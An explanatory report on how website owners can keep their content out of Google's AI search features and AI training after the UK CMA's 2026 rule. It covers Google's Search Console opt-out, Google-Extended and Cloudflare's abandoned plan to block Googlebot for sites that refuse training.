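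The ranking protection removes the main drawback of the nosnippet tag, since a site that opts out should keep its ordinary search snippets. Google is not allowed to introduce a ranking signal intended to push such a site down the results, but the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect. Google gave the example of a publisher that leaves AI Overviews, loses chances to attract clicks and may then lose traffic. The ban on penalties also applies outside the UK, because the CMA did not want publishers to fear retaliation in other countries.

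The controls have another gap. Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still obtain the site's content from open-source datasets whose creators collected it legally. Publishers objected that this could defeat their opt-outs and that the legality of some datasets was in dispute. The CMA kept the exception because anyone can use such datasets. To prevent this, a publisher would also have to keep its pages out of the datasets.

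The rule does not require Google to pay for content. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, but some publishers said that AI Overviews were too prominent for them to leave. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the regulator to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA said it would monitor new deals and the further AI changes to Search that Google had announced in May. It said it would bring forward measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed, but did not set a threshold for doing so.

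## What has changed for websites since the decision?

Google began testing an opt-out for its AI search features with some UK site owners on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its rule. In February, less than four months earlier, a Google executive had called the work a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land (2026).

### How Google's opt-out works

The opt-out is a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. It covers AI Overviews, including those in Discover, and AI Mode. When an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to its pages in those features and using them to ground AI responses. The pages stay in the ordinary search results, and Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal there.

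By early July, some site owners in the United States and elsewhere had the setting too, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google completed the worldwide release on 31 August.

Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, says the setting applies to a Search Console "property", which can be a whole domain, a subdomain or a section such as example.com/business/. Each section follows the setting of the property above it unless its owner chooses otherwise, so a newspaper could exclude its news section and leave its recipes in. Since October, Google has told the owner of a domain when a section overrides the main setting, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control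 Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. Some descriptions make the setting sound less flexible than it is. For example, a marketing agency's guide, *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site* (Fernandez, 2026), says that a site cannot exclude one language folder and keep another.

The setting also works faster than the nosnippet tag, which can take months. Google says excluded content generally disappears within one or two days, though some may remain in its caches. A publisher that excludes its whole site should have to wait only once, because the setting isn't tied to particular articles.

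According to the help page, Google may still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search in general, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries. The setting doesn't affect training. Google tells owners to control that with Google-Extended, which now also covers the models that write AI answers in Search. Google warns that similar material from other sites may still appear in those answers.

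Site owners have little data to help them decide whether to opt out. Google released a new report alongside the setting that shows how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, which pages appeared, and in which countries. At the worldwide release, the report did not include clicks or the queries that led to the appearances, so a publisher could not tell from it how many readers it would lose by opting out. A publisher could opt out and watch its total traffic from Google, but a news site's traffic also rises and falls with the news, which makes the effect of opting out hard to isolate.

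Websites that opt out of Google's AI search features risk losing considerable visibility. Google said in June that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion. Google has also started to show Top Stories, its selection of current news articles, inside AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. A news publisher that opts out would presumably lose those links as well.

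### What the law requires, and when

Google offered the setting voluntarily until 3 December 2026, when most of the CMA's requirements took effect. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages from grounding in Search. The rule runs until 10 October 2030, when Google's current designation ends.

Click data will be an early test of Google's compliance. The CMA's rule requires Google to tell publishers how many users click through from its AI features, what share of users that is, and where in the answer the publisher's link appeared. The report Google released worldwide in August did not meet that requirement. Google had said in June that it would add more metrics over time, but Fernandez noted in early September that it had not said when it would add click data.

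Fernandez also found no figures on how many sites had opted out or what happened to their traffic. The first official data should come in Google's compliance report, which is due by 3 January 2027. The report will cover the period to 3 December and must include publishers' use of each control. Google will send the full report to the CMA, which expects to make Google publish a summary or non-confidential version, so outsiders may not see all the figures.

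The CMA's rule covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK, but Google released the setting worldwide. French and American publishers can therefore use it too, though the rule does not require Google to keep it working for readers outside the UK. On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' content for AI without appropriate payment or a workable opt-out. The investigation was still open in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

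### Cloudflare's plan to block Googlebot

None of this led Google to separate its search and AI crawlers. On 1 July 2026, four weeks after the CMA's decision, Cloudflare announced that it would use its own network to press for the separation.

Lee and Becker explained the plan in *Your site, your rules*, a post on Cloudflare's blog. The company would sort AI-related crawling into three uses that customers could allow or block. "Search" meant building an index to answer later queries. "Agent" meant software acting for a person in real time, such as a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question. "Training" meant collecting material to train or fine-tune a model.

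Cloudflare's older "Block AI bots" button stopped crawlers that collected only training data, so it let Googlebot through. From 15 September, Cloudflare would classify each crawler by all its uses and apply the strictest matching rule. It counted Googlebot as both Search and Training, so a site that allowed Search but blocked Training would block Googlebot, along with Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Cloudflare hoped the change would "encourage mixed use crawlers to separate out search from agent use and training" (Engadget, *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*).

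The plan would have affected existing customers who blocked training, whether through the new controls or the old button, which more than a million had switched on by July 2025. It would also have affected new domains, where Cloudflare intended to block Training and Agent crawlers by default on pages with ads, reasoning that site owners place ads for people to see. Cloudflare (2026) confirmed in its changelog that this default would apply to crawlers that combined search and training. Most articles on an ad-funded news site carry ads, so a new site that kept the default could have lost most of its Google listings.

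Customers could avoid the change by going to their security settings before 15 September and confirming that they did not want to block such crawlers. Cloudflare promised to send reminders. But customers who had pressed a button to block AI companies without losing their search traffic would now have to act to keep that traffic.

Search specialists quickly noticed that the new rules could block Google's search crawler. Southern (2026) drew attention to this the next day in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*. Another commentary, *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, called it a "trap" because a customer who ticked a box about AI training would also be blocking Google Search.

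Cloudflare's evidence to the CMA supported the objection. The company had argued that websites could not realistically block Googlebot, yet it was preparing to block it on behalf of customers who might not notice. There was a case for acting together, since a single site that blocks Google mostly harms itself, while Cloudflare serves enough of the web that blocking Google across its customers' sites would have made search results noticeably worse. But any customer who understood the change had a strong reason to opt out, so the pressure on Google would have come largely from customers who didn't understand it, and they would have lost readers.

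### The retreat

Cloudflare changed course before the deadline. On 21 August, *Say it once* (Lee, 2026) announced that a crawler used for both search and training could keep its access to sites that refused training if its operator met four conditions. The operator had to honour a no-training preference in robots.txt and offer an opt-out from AI summaries. It also had to give site owners a record of which URLs had been available for training, with data on how their pages performed in search, and show publicly that refusing training did not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

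Cloudflare also dropped the July defaults. New domains would start with no blocks unless the customer said at sign-up that the site made money from ads. In that case, Cloudflare would set training to a new option, "Disallow", which asked mixed-use crawlers not to train on the site but let them in for search.

Cloudflare completed the change on 15 September. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced the label "Accountable" for crawlers under the new conditions and described a "shared model with Apple, Google, and Microsoft". *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) set out the four choices customers now have for AI training.

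| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Allowed, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages, including for search |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, including for search |

About 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network blocked training, while fewer than 1% blocked search. Cloudflare turned the existing training blocks into the robots.txt request. Under the July plan, those sites would have shut out Googlebot unless their owners had opted out. Customers can still shut out Googlebot, but they now have to choose Block to do it.

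The new arrangement required little change to Google's crawling. Googlebot still makes the same requests for both search and AI, and Cloudflare's firewall still lets them through. Lee's sample robots.txt file disallows a made-up crawler called "MixedUseBot-Extended". Google's real equivalent is almost certainly the Google-Extended line that Cloudflare already offered in 2025.

Cloudflare admitted in its September post that a line in robots.txt would not be enough, and said it would also publish each operator's behaviour on Radar, its public data site, and block crawlers that ignored the rules. Cloudflare can see when a crawler requests a forbidden page, so these measures work against crawlers that do so, but not against Googlebot, which has permission to fetch the page for search. As Rijo pointed out, what happens to a page after it is fetched depends on the operator honouring the website's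 preference.

Bot Preference Sync, the feature that writes these requests, is on by default for new Cloudflare customers and works from three broad settings for Search, Agent and Training. In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, Manic (2026) objected that these settings cannot express a different policy for each crawler. For example, a publisher that has licensed its archive to one AI company may want to admit that company's training crawler and refuse all others. Cloudflare's response is that such customers can turn the feature off and write robots.txt themselves.

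### Which of the conditions has Google met?

A company can have the Accountable label before it meets every condition. Apple, Google and Microsoft either meet the conditions or have promised to do so by a set date, according to Cyberdine Systems' *Cloudflare*, a summary by a Swiss web host. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reported that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing's support for the robots.txt request was still pending. Microsoft aims to support it in early 2027. Until then, a site that chooses Disallow AI Training still lets Bingbot in, even though Microsoft does not yet follow the request.

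Google is further along, but its position differs from one condition to the next.

| Cloudflare's condition | What Google offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Honour a no-training preference | Google-Extended | Met |
| Offer an opt-out from AI summaries | The Search Console setting | Met worldwide since 31 August |
| Report by URL what was available for training, with search data | Page-level data on appearances in AI features | Search data available; training report not established |
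| Show publicly that refusing training does not hurt search results | A statement that Google-Extended does not affect ranking | Asserted, not demonstrated |

The training report is the biggest gap. No major operator offered one when Cloudflare set the conditions in August, according to PPC Land (2026). Even a complete report might help publishers less than they hope, because Cloudflare asked for the pages "made available for training", which a site could largely work out from its own robots.txt file and server logs. A list of the pages Google actually put into a model would be far more useful, but Cloudflare didn't ask for one.

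The condition on search results may also have become easier to meet. In August, Lee wanted operators to show that refusing training did not harm a site's search results. By September, according to Cyberdine Systems, they only had to give an assurance of this, which Google had been doing for Google-Extended long before Cloudflare asked. Showing it would require evidence, perhaps a comparison of the rankings of similar sites that had and had not refused training.

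### What can a news site refuse now?

A news site that wanted readers from Google Search in 2025 but didn't want to appear in AI Overviews can now use Search Console to exclude its content from Google's AI search features. It can keep its snippets and doesn't need Cloudflare to opt out.

Cloudflare's new Disallow AI Training setting covers only training, so a site that uses only this setting can still appear in AI Overviews. Google's Search Console setting takes a site out of AI answers but leaves its pages available for training. A publisher that wants to refuse both must use the Search Console setting and also disallow Google-Extended, either by editing robots.txt or by letting Cloudflare do it. It must also avoid Cloudflare's Block option if it wants to stay in Google Search.

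Cloudflare's Disallow AI Training option also blocks the training crawlers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, which could help or hurt a website. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. But Cyberdine Systems, which welcomes AI crawlers on its own site, counted 3,295 visits from training and indexing crawlers in ten days and no human visitors from AI services. One small company's logs are weak evidence about newspapers. A publisher worried only about Google can add the Google-Extended line itself, without blocking the other companies' crawlers.

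The publisher can check some of Google's promises. It can search for its own stories to see whether AI Overviews link to them, and its appearances in the Search Console report should fall to zero. But Google compiles that report, and an answer that used an article without linking to it would be hard to detect. The publisher also cannot check whether Google trained on an article, or distinguish a small ranking penalty from normal changes in search rankings. On those points it still has to trust Google, although in the UK the CMA can now demand evidence.
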